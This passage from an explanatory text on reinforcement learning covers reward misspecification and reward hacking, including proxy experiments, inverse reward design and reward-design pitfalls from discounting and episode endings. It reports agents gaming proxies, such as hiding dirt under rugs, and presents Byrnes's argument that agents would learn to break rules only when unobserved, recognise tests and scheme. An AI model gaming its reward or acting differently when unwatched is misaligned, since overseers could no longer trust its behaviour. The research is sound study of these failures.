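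Q becomes hackable too if the agent can mix policies. If it follows A in a quarter of its episodes and C in the rest, its return is 0.25 under Q and 1.5 under the true reward. Policy B has a lower return under Q (0) but a higher true return (2).

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same return or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If policies are pictured as points on a map, each reward's return rises steadily in one direction. When the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ, some small move raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because there is still room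 to move in every direction.

For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant, as long as the policies differ in what they do. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies swap places in the ranking. Before they swap, they must tie at some point, as B and C do under Q.

Potential-based shaping meets the strict standard because it preserves the ranking of policies, but hardly any other hand-written proxy does. However, a proxy counts as "hackable" if a harmful change exists, whether or not training would find it. The definition also counts harmless cases, in which some elaborate behavior has a low proxy return and a high true one. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They accept that the definition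 may be too strict, so the theorem is better evidence that guarantees are hard to get than that most proxies fail.

### Larger networks and sudden failures

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the faults into three kinds. A misweighting includes the right things but gives them the wrong importance. An ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same idea. A scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. The table shows how the true reward changed as they made the agents' neural networks larger.

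| Environment | Proxy | Kind of fault | True reward fell | Suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed, not commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed near the merge only | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalizes harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | – |
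| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | – |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk, not cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, and the other faults did harm in four of five. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and larger errors in the weights might have done more damage. In Riverraid, the misweighted proxy lowered the true reward when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer.

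The clearest sudden change in behavior came from rewarding average speed. Agents controlled some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The highway cars were far more numerous and no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the people on the ramp were stuck and the average commute got longer. Testing only the small networks would have given a designer no warning of this.

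In the epidemic example, the reward left out the political damage that restrictions can cause. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but people had to accept the restrictions before they could see many infections. The insulin example is more debatable. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk, but the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. That is a failure only if the patient's true aim is to save money, and many patients would choose the proxy, which rewards lower risk.

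Pan and colleagues also compared proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of each agent. The two were strongly positively correlated in most environments, yet hacking still occurred. Because these 2022 results come from small networks trained from scratch, they are weak evidence about the size at which a modern system would change its behavior. They do show that a proxy can look good under ordinary behavior and still fail when an agent optimizes it.

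Later definitions start from that observation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. It calls a proxy hackable if the best policy under the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy, so small disagreements in ranking don't all count as faults. Average speed in the merging task is hackable by this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition to analyze a method that corrects a written reward with feedback, and proves that the repaired reward is not hackable. This guarantees only that the resulting policy does no worse than the reference policy, so the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

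### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants instead of taking it literally. Alice chose the reward because it worked on the training maps, so it provides evidence about what she wants on those maps but almost none about lava.

Their method, inverse reward design, describes each route by a list of features φ, such as the number of cells of each terrain, and scores it as w · φ, where w is a list of weights. The robot first works out how it would behave on the training maps under Alice's written weights, and records the average features of that behavior, $\tilde\phi$. It then judges how plausible any other weights w are as Alice's true ones:

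$$P(w \mid \text{written reward}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot considers the written reward, and β is how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing rewards. The numerator is large if Alice's reward leads to behavior that w scores highly. Z(w) adds up the same expression over all the rewards Alice could have written, so that w doesn't become more probable just by scoring every behavior highly. Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving the planning problem for every possible reward, so the researchers approximate it.

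The training maps contain no lava, so the lava weight affects neither the numerator nor Z(w). If the robot's initial range for the lava weight was −10 to +10, that range is the same after training. The robot learns much more about the weights for dirt and grass.

The robot also needs a rule for acting on this uncertainty. If it maximized its expected reward, it would value lava at the average of the possible values, here 0, and walk through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample many plausible sets of weights and score each cell by the worst of them, so lava counts as about −10. These scores need a reference point, because adding a constant to every option can change which one looks safest. The average features from training worked best as that reference.

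"Inverse Reward Design" trained robots on maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass, then tested them on maps where 5% of the cells were lava. Robots that inferred what the designer might have intended entered the lava in fewer runs than robots that took the reward literally. The same was true in a harder version, where the robots received 50 raw measurements per cell and no label for lava. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings for lava, and one of them indicated the target. The robot that took the reward literally could head for the lava, while the robot that inferred the designer's intent went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

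The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target and the written reward used those labels. The robot then had to infer weights for the raw measurements from behavior planned on the classified map, and classification is not a weighted sum of those measurements. Because the method is cautious, the robot also avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest having the robot ask the designer about such cases. They assumed that rewards are weighted sums of features, and they chose the written rewards themselves or at random, so the tests don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula is meant to handle. The method also wouldn't prevent the flipped brick, because that fault was present during training and a robot that trusts the designer's training results would conclude that the designer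 wanted the brick flipped.

### Penalizing known exploits

Another approach is to keep the proxy and constrain how the agent may raise it. Osei (2026) tested this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, using a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The agent can vacuum up dirt, carry it to the bin one unit at a time, or cover a dirty cell with a rug. The proxy is a sensor's count of cells that don't look dirty, which starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is the number of units of dirt that reach the bin.

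The sensor barely distinguished covering dirt from delivering it. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covered dirt averaged a count of 24.0 and delivered nothing, while one that delivered dirt averaged a count of 23.9 and 3.6 deliveries. Osei then trained two agents on a single layout, one on the proxy alone and the other with added penalties of 2 for each rug and 2 for still holding dirt when the episode ended.

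| | Proxy only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Units delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Rugs used | 2 | 0 |

The penalties worked, but they may not have been enough by themselves. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data overwrote the demonstrations partway through training, and the agent then drifted back toward its old behavior.

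Osei also proves an identity for this grid. Each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor ends up under a rug, in the bin or in the agent's hands, so the gain in the proxy equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalized events. If the designer allows at most K penalized events, the agent must deliver at least the proxy gain minus K. The published results fit the identity but contain two inconsistencies. The penalized agent has one penalized event and hid no dirt under rugs, so it must have ended the episode holding dirt, but Osei writes that this behavior had disappeared. For the other agent, the reported gain is 2, but the count rises from 20 to 23.

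The identity also implies that with a penalty of 1 instead of 2, the proxy minus the penalties would equal the true reward, ignoring discounting and shaping. So although Osei didn't give the agent the true reward, the penalties supply the same information. A designer who can detect every rug and every undelivered unit could have rewarded deliveries in the first place. Constraints are more useful when the designer knows some of the exploits and can detect them more easily than success, but they don't cover exploits nobody has thought of.

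Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, similarly argues that an agent can satisfy every constraint and still hack its reward. Singha's method instead reduces the reward wherever several value estimates differ or people disagree about how good an action is. In small grid tasks with simulated people, this cut hacking incidents by up to 93.6%. The method assumes that rewards are more likely to be wrong where there is disagreement. The brick reward would be a hard case for it, because the formula always gave 0.25 for a flipped brick, and value estimates trained on enough flips would converge.

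### The objection to rewarding outward behavior

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that better measurement won't be enough. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. This includes nearly every hand-written reward, as well as rewards learned from human judgments of an AI's answers. Under such a reward, a penalty for stealing is the same as a penalty for getting caught stealing. No overseer catches everything, so the agent sometimes gets more reward by breaking a rule unnoticed. Over a long training run, breaking the rule only when no one will notice is rewarded more consistently than always obeying it. Byrnes concludes that a sufficiently capable agent would end up scheming, which means acting cooperatively while looking for chances to do serious harm.

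Byrnes rejects the idea that penalties would teach a general dislike of rule-breaking. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes still wants to leave if a riot opens the gates, and Byrnes argues that an agent caught in a staged test would likewise learn to recognize tests. It seems simple enough for an agent to learn that rule-breaking is penalized except when it goes undetected, since game-playing agents already learn that Pac-Man's ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue. The argument is mainly about a future AI that plans and learns as Byrnes thinks the human brain does. Byrnes extends it to language models only if reinforcement learning becomes the source of most of their ability.

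The best answer to Byrnes's post comes from a commenter, who says that overseers don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. Suppose breaking a rule earns a reward of 1 and getting caught brings a penalty of 20. If the overseer catches a random 10% of violations, each violation loses 1 on average, so the agent learns to obey even though most violations succeed. If the overseer always misses one recognizable type of violation, that type gains 1 every time. The brick reward had this second kind of fault, since it rewarded every flip. Byrnes's conclusion therefore requires the gaps in oversight to be predictable to the agent, and a more capable agent would be better at predicting them.

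The same reader adds that each reward covers a limited period, so training wouldn't reinforce a plot that succeeds only later. Byrnes answers that people make plans far longer than any period over which they have been rewarded, such as a ten-year-old's 30-year career plan. Byrnes also says the claim concerns what the AI would want to do if it were sure of success, not whether it would get the chance. This makes the claim narrower than it first appears, but it still depends on a kind of AI that nobody has built.

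Byrnes prefers a reward that also depends on what is happening inside the agent. *Reward Function Design* (2025) uses human pride as a model, because people feel good when they imagine that someone they admire would approve, even if no one is watching. Another reader objects that an imperfect reward of this kind has the same weakness, because an agent could learn to produce the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agrees and says the pessimistic argument still applies to some internal rewards, such as curiosity.

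## Errors from weights, discounting and episode endings

A reward function can include the right terms and still favor the wrong behavior, because the agent maximizes their sum. Suppose a car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 for crashing. A car that advances four steps and then crashes has a return of 3, while a car that stays parked has a return of 0.

Knox uses this example in lectures, and Knox and colleagues found the same fault in published work. They compared leaving a car parked with driving well until a crash halfway to the destination. Of the nine driving reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave a higher return to the drive that crashed, although one of those was for a racing video game, where a crash matters less. Another of the seven was the speed reward used by Min and colleagues, under which ten steps at top speed offset the penalty for a collision.

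### Choosing the weights

If designers raise the crash penalty to discourage crashes, an agent that still drives badly may learn that it does best by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true weight as the agent improves.

Weights and discounting also interact. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) combined a reward for good outcomes at the end of treatment with short-term rewards during it. The short-term rewards stopped mattering when the final reward had a high weight. With a low weight, the final reward didn't influence early decisions unless the discount factor was high, and a high discount factor can make the value estimates much noisier.

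Sometimes no reasonable weight on a penalty is enough to produce the intended behavior. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars whose size it could not observe. With a penalty only for contact, the arm learned to pass 9.6 mm from the pillars. A penalty 25 times larger increased this gap to 9.9 mm, and one 50 times larger increased it to 17.3 mm. A separate penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar led to a gap of 47.9 mm. When Hao made the pillars almost twice as thick, the arm trained with this separate penalty reached its goal safely in 89% of trials, compared with 18% for the arm trained with the largest contact penalty. A contact penalty is zero at every distance short of contact, so it favored a gap only because the pillars in this task moved slightly at random.

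### Crashing to avoid a long walk

Suppose the designer of the corridor robot subtracts the remaining distance d after every step. Each step closer to the charger then costs less than the one before. Without discounting, walking straight from cell 0 has a return of

$$-(9 + 8 + 7 + \dots + 1 + 0) = -45$$

Suppose there is also a stairwell beside cell 0, and a fall ends the episode with a penalty of 20. The robot gets −20 by falling and −45 by walking to the charger, so the best policy is to fall. Walking from a cell d steps from the charger gives a total reward of −d(d − 1)/2. If every cell had a stairwell beside it, the robot would fall when it was seven or more steps away and walk when it was closer.

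The designer can fix this by making the penalty for falling larger than 45. The designer can also keep subtracting the distance after a fall until the time limit, so that the robot gains nothing by ending the episode early.

Walking straight is now the best policy, but a robot that still moves at random during training would do much better by falling. The random walk takes 100 steps on average to reach the charger and has an average return of −660 under this reward, while the penalty for falling is only 50.

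*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the same effect in balancing a pendulum. If the designer penalizes the agent at every step and ends the episode when the pendulum tips too far, tipping it over becomes a local optimum. An agent can also avoid penalties by doing nothing. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained on penalties alone finished every run with a success rate of zero.

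### Waiting next to the charger

A positive reward at every step can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the robot can stand still, earns 1/(1 + d²) after each step, and the episode ends when it reaches the charger or after 100 steps. After nine steps it reaches cell 9, where it can earn 0.5 per step. Waiting there for the remaining 91 steps earns 45.5, while moving to the charger earns 1 and ends the episode.

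The best policy is to wait for 90 steps and arrive on the last one, which earns 46. As with one-sided progress, a fixed bonus for arriving doesn't help.

The simplest repair is to let the episode continue after arrival. The robot then earns 1 per step at the charger, so moving there immediately earns 91. The designer could also subtract 1 from the reward at every step, so that waiting in cell 9 earns −0.5 per step and arriving earns 0. But walking from cell 0 would then earn about −8 in total, so falling down the stairs would again give a higher return if the penalty for falling were smaller than about 8.

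In *Sight Over Site* (2025), an inspection robot stayed still because it received a positive reward at each step for facing its target. The full reward function also has a small penalty for each step, a reward of 10 for finishing and a penalty of 10 for running out of time. One design considered in the ventilation study gave the outcome reward at every step. Such rewards typically favor longer episodes, but this one did not because it fell to zero as treatment approached its maximum length.

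### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same constant c to every reward seems harmless because it doesn't change which steps earn more than others. Over an episode of T steps, the return becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t (R_{t+1} + c) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R_{t+1} + c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

In an endless task with γ below 1, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves this from the Bellman equation. If the agent can end the episode, its actions affect the episode length T. Without discounting, the constant adds cT to the return, so a positive c favors long episodes and a negative c favors short ones.

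The table shows this for a corridor with a reward of −1 per step, a penalty of 20 for falling and no discounting.

| Constant added | Walk to the charger (10 steps) | Fall at once (1 step) | Wander until the time limit (100 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −30 | **−22** | −300 |
| 0 | **−10** | −20 | −100 |
| +2 | 10 | −18 | **100** |

Of these three behaviors, walking is best only if the constant is between about −1.1 and 1. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a test of this. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. In one version every reward is +1, so the agent should keep moving, and in the other every reward is −1, so it should end the episode immediately.

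Müller and Kudenko point out that adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of −c/(1 − γ). The potential has to be zero when the episode ends, so the designer can make the change harmless by adding c/(1 − γ), rather than c, to the last reward. Every episode then gains the same discounted total, however long it lasts.

In walking tasks, designers often add a survival bonus, a constant reward for every step on which the robot hasn't fallen. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5. The robot fell forward when the bonus was too small and stood still when it was too large.

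Learned rewards can have the same problem. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) examined methods that learn a reward from expert demonstrations. Some of these methods use formulas that give only positive rewards, which encourage the agent to prolong the episode, while others give only negative rewards, which encourage it to finish early. When a reward is learned from people's choices between pairs of behaviors, those choices may not determine the constant added to every step's reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) sets this constant by adding endless steps with zero reward after each episode.

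*ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) deliberately subtracted a constant from the reward. Its system recommends a series of items to lead a user toward a target item and decides how long the series should be. Because each added item had a positive reward on average, the system soon produced nearly identical series of the maximum length. Subtracting the average reward removed the automatic gain from adding items and led to better results. The constant had to be accurate, because a small error made the series either too long or trivially short.

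Adding a constant to the reward can affect learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) found that such a shift significantly affected trained agents, but that the sign of the reward wasn't the main reason. The standard software it used limits the combined size of updates to the value estimates and the policy, so large value updates can make the policy updates smaller.

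### Discounting and the length of a step

Discounting gives an agent a reason to put off penalties. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 0.05 per step for a worn wheel, and a single penalty of 10 for repairing it permanently. Over 1,000 steps the penalties for the worn wheel add up to 50, so the repair is worthwhile. But with γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties for never repairing the wheel add up to only 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, so the best policy is never to repair it.

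Delaying a penalty C by one step reduces its discounted value by (1 − γ)C. Here that reduction is 0.1 per step, twice the worn wheel's penalty per step. With γ = 0.999, the reduction is only 0.01, so the robot repairs the wheel immediately. The same incentive led the four-legged robot trained by Rudin and colleagues to wait and then sprint.

Discounting can also change which reward the agent pursues. Knox gives the example of two loops that start and end in the same place. One gives a reward of 1 on its first step and 0 on its second, while the other gives 0 and then 2. The second loop is better if 2γ is greater than 1, so the best choice changes at γ = 0.5.

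Because γ applies per step, its effect depends on how long a step lasts. With steps of 100 milliseconds, which are common in driving research, a reward loses 90% of its weight after 2.2 seconds at γ = 0.9, 23 seconds at γ = 0.99 and almost 4 minutes at γ = 0.999. If the designer halves the step length without changing γ, these times halve too. To keep them the same, the designer must replace γ with its square root, so 0.99 becomes about 0.995.

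The step length also changes the balance between rewards given at every step and rewards given once. Suppose the corridor robot moves half a cell at a time but is still penalized by its remaining distance after each step. The penalties for walking to the charger now total 95 instead of 45, so a penalty of 50 for falling is no longer enough to make walking the better choice. If the designer also halves the distance penalty, the total falls to 47.5 and walking is again better.

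Knox recommends leaving the true return undiscounted in tasks that end, even if the learning algorithm uses a discount to make training more stable. Without discounting, an arrival reward needs a step penalty to favor short routes. Keeping the two discount factors separate makes the unrepaired wheel easier to notice but doesn't prevent it, because the algorithm still trains the agent with its own discount.

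### Time limits

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the effect of a time limit with two states. The agent can stay in the first for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It can't leave the second state, where it loses 1 on every further step. With a time limit, the best policy is to jump on the last step, so the episode ends before the agent loses anything. Without a limit, the agent should jump only if the discount factor γ is below 0.5.

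An agent that can't tell how much time is left can't learn to jump on the last step, because the first state looks the same at every step. The waiting robot in the corridor also needs a clock to arrive exactly on step 100, but without one it can earn 45.5 by never arriving.

The fix Pardo and colleagues recommend depends on why the time limit exists. If it is part of the task, the agent should observe the remaining time. A simulated one-legged robot that could observe it learned to dive forward at the end to gain extra distance, which makes sense in a timed race but not for a robot that should keep hopping.

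If the time limit exists only to make training practical, the algorithm should add its estimate of the future return when time runs out, as if the episode had continued. With this change, the hopping robot trained on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes distinguishing time limits from true endings as standard practice for algorithms that reuse old experience.

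This doesn't repair a reward that favors waiting. At γ = 0.99, waiting in cell 9 forever is worth 50, while moving to the charger is worth 1. Moving is better only if γ is below 0.5.

### A wrong objective or unfinished training

An agent that falls into a pit or waits may have found the best policy under a bad reward, or it may not have learned the best policy yet. Jueng's *Q-Learning Lab* (July 2026) shows how the same behavior can have either cause, using a 5 × 5 grid with a goal eight steps from the start and a pit four steps away. Reaching either one ends the episode. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, normally −10 for reaching the pit, and −0.1 for every other step, with a discount factor γ of 0.95. Users can change the pit's penalty to a reward.

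Going to the goal has a return of 6.38. If the pit pays R, going there costs 0.1 on each of three steps before the last one pays R, so the two routes are equally good when

$$0.95^3 R - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) = 6.38$$

This gives R = 7.774. Discounting contributes to this result because the pit is closer. Without discounting, the pit's reward would have to exceed 9.6 for the pit to be the better choice.

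Jueng trained ten agents with a pit reward of 20 and ten with a pit reward of 5. Each agent trained for 600 episodes and chose a random action 30% of the time.

| Pit reward | Return from the goal | Return from the pit | Best policy | Agents that learned to enter the pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | Pit | 10 of 10 |
| +5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | Goal | 10 of 10 |

The agents learned the best policy for a wrong objective when the reward was 20. When it was 5, the written reward was still higher for reaching the goal, but the agents kept ending their episodes in the pit before they could find it. Jueng at first mistook the second result for reward hacking.

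The two cases need different fixes. With a pit reward of 20, the designer has to change the reward, because better learning would only make the agent enter the pit more reliably. With a pit reward of 5, the designer could keep the reward and improve exploration, for example by starting with higher value estimates. Lowering the pit reward would also help, but the agents' failure doesn't mean that the original reward ranked the two routes wrongly.

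In a small grid, a computer can calculate the best policy exactly. In larger tasks, the designer can script or demonstrate the intended behavior and add up its rewards. If that total is higher than the total for the agent's behavior, the agent hasn't found the best policy. If it is lower, the reward function ranks the unwanted behavior above that demonstration, though a better demonstration might still score higher than both.

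Hao's robot arm probably failed because its training was unfinished. In early tests, collisions ended the episode, and an arm without the penalty for coming close to the pillars eventually collided in every trial. Hao describes this as a failure to learn, and the published weights support this. If the arm starts 30 cm from its goal and stays within that distance, reaching the goal in ten steps brings at most 3.5 in penalties and a bonus of 5, so the return is positive. A collision has a negative return, so it isn't the best policy. But staying 30 cm away for all 100 steps brings 35 in penalties, so an arm that can't yet reach its goal can get a higher return by colliding early. Hao solved this by letting episodes continue after a collision.

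In another example, a standard simulated humanoid earns a survival bonus of 5 per step, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000. Walking steadily for the same time earns the bonus plus a reward for moving forward. But a robot that is learning to walk often falls, which ends the episode, so it loses the remaining bonuses. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) therefore describes standing still as a likely local optimum, and it subtracts the bonus during training so that the robot loses less by trying to walk. Because a fall ends the episode, subtracting the bonus can also change the best policy, so designers who do this should still compare the trained robots on the original reward.

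## How designers write, revise and check reward functions

Most designers develop reward functions by trial and error. They write one, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the function and train again. Rudin and colleagues, for example, added a penalty for stalling after their robot learned to wait and then sprint. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from companies and universities, and 22 had used trial and error on their most recent reward function.

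Fifteen of them had started from a reward function in a publication or shared code, and 15 had relied on intuition about how the agent would learn (they could give several answers). To judge the result, 18 watched the trained agent and 15 plotted a separate measure of performance, but only two scored example trajectories. When the agent behaved badly, 13 changed the reward function because learning had stalled and seven because they had found a loophole.

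Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their reward functions for driving. All eight groups that answered had picked some terms and then adjusted the terms or their weights until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues object to this practice because a reward function defines the problem, so a designer who changes it to help one algorithm also changes the problem that the algorithm is supposed to solve.

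Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. The designer can tune a shaping reward that is separate from the true reward, or correct the true reward after learning something new about the task from an agent's behavior. Trial and error also catches obvious faults. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards, perhaps because the designers had already found and removed them.

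### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

A reward function can overfit, working well with the algorithm and settings the designer tested but badly with others. Booth and colleagues looked for this in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. Drinking removes its thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each step. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry.

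Each reward function in the test consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. Booth and colleagues chose the numbers from nine values between −1 and 1. They excluded some functions that would obviously keep the agent at the water and trained ten Q-learning agents on each of the remaining 5,196. Then they changed one setting, trained new agents, and compared how the reward functions ranked by the true measure before and after the change.

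The table shows how well the rankings agreed, measured by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relationship. Booth and colleagues used 107 reward functions written by experts for the comparison of algorithms, which took more computing time.

| What changed | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
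|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Any other pair among PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A reward function can work well with one discount factor or learning algorithm and poorly with another. One function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 training runs, agents spent about 94,000 steps fed with a discount factor (γ) of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with 0.99. Another function scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues had selected it because of that gap, which narrowed in 30 new runs but remained large, with scores of about 139,000 and 15,000.

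These correlations reflect more than overfitting. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best under a reward function, as well as how easily an agent learns that policy. But changing the learning rate can't change the best policy, and its correlation was almost as low. Chance differences between training runs also lower the correlations, so the true agreement is probably somewhat higher.

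Overfitting a reward function matters most when researchers compare algorithms, because the algorithm they tuned it on has an advantage over the others. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward function twice, once as part of the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm.

### Thirty experts on one small grid

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and most were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The ten whose agents performed best earned a $10 bonus. The first 12 used a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 used a 4 × 4 grid.

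The experts tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each. Every available algorithm could learn from the true measure, yet 97% of the experts added shaping. To check the final reward functions, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each and compared it with the best policy under the true measure. 83% of the reward functions led to equally good results when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. More than half of the experts had therefore written a reward function that failed in at least one layout. This supports the assumption behind inverse reward design that a written reward is reliable evidence only about the cases its designer had in mind.

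The main cause was that experts scored each step separately, while the agent maximizes the sum of rewards over time. In the interviews, 83% described ranking the four states from best to worst and assigning numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up.

| State | True measure | Expert's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
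| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

A reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty can make it best for the agent to keep drinking and never eat, though the value may look reasonable because that state is better than being both hungry and thirsty. The agent can earn 0.3 on every step by standing at the water and drinking. Suppose the food is 9 steps away, the longest distance on the smaller grid. The agent earns 0.3 on each step there, 1 for each meal, and about −1 on each step back, because by then it is hungry and thirsty. A trip with k meals therefore earns about 2.7 + k − 9, while drinking for the same 18 + k steps earns 0.3(18 + k). The trip is better only if the agent eats at least 17 times before it gets thirsty, and on average it can eat only about ten times.

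Many experts also seem to have overfitted their reward functions. Among 22 who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layout, 15 had rejected a function that did much better than their final choice with PPO, A2C or DDQN at standard settings. One of them rejected a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031. Booth and colleagues didn't rerun the experts' own algorithms and settings, so this test can't distinguish overfitting from a bad choice. The study also covered only one task, gave participants little time and recruited mostly students. However, the experts had only four numbers to set, and most real reward functions can go wrong in many more ways.

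### Eight checks

A designer can find some of these faults without training an agent. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. They used the first to identify reward shaping in 13 of 19 driving publications and considered two more publications debatable.

| Check | What the designer looks for | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of a result | Separate them from the true reward and use a safe shaping method, or remove them |
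| Preference order | Two outcomes that people rank one way and the returns rank the other way | Change the reward to match people's ranking |
| Indifference point | A level of risk that people would not accept | Change the reward to match an acceptable risk |
| Loopholes | Bad behavior in a trained agent that the reward encourages | Remove the encouragement |
| Missing attributes | Results that people care about but no term measures | Add terms for them |
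| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same result | Merge or separate them |
| Trial and error | Changes that help the agent learn but don't improve the measurement of the task | Limit such changes to a separate shaping reward |
| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, ending rule or step length | Write out the full problem |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, but failing one of the other four is only a warning. For example, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car, but the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear.

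To check for a loophole, the designer can take a recorded episode, change it just enough to remove the bad behavior, and calculate both returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the behavior.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, examined driving rewards again three years later and found similar gaps. Nine of the publications they reviewed had no term for passenger comfort. Many gave every collision the same penalty, from a low-speed bump to hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They call for a framework for validating reward functions and suggest adding a continuous risk penalty based on the time left before a collision. This would penalize near misses, but it rewards a way of driving, so under the first of the eight checks it belongs in a separate shaping reward.

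### How many crashes a reward function accepts

The third check turns a reward function into a crash rate. It compares staying parked with a gamble between a successful drive and a crash, and finds the probability of success p at which the two have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Knox and colleagues calculated this for the intersection reward by Isele and colleagues, which gives +1 for crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. They assumed that crossing the roughly 20 meters takes 4 seconds, that a crash happens halfway, and that a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit.

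| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Successful drive | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
| Parked | 100 × (−0.01) | −1 |
| Crash halfway | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |

Solving for p gives

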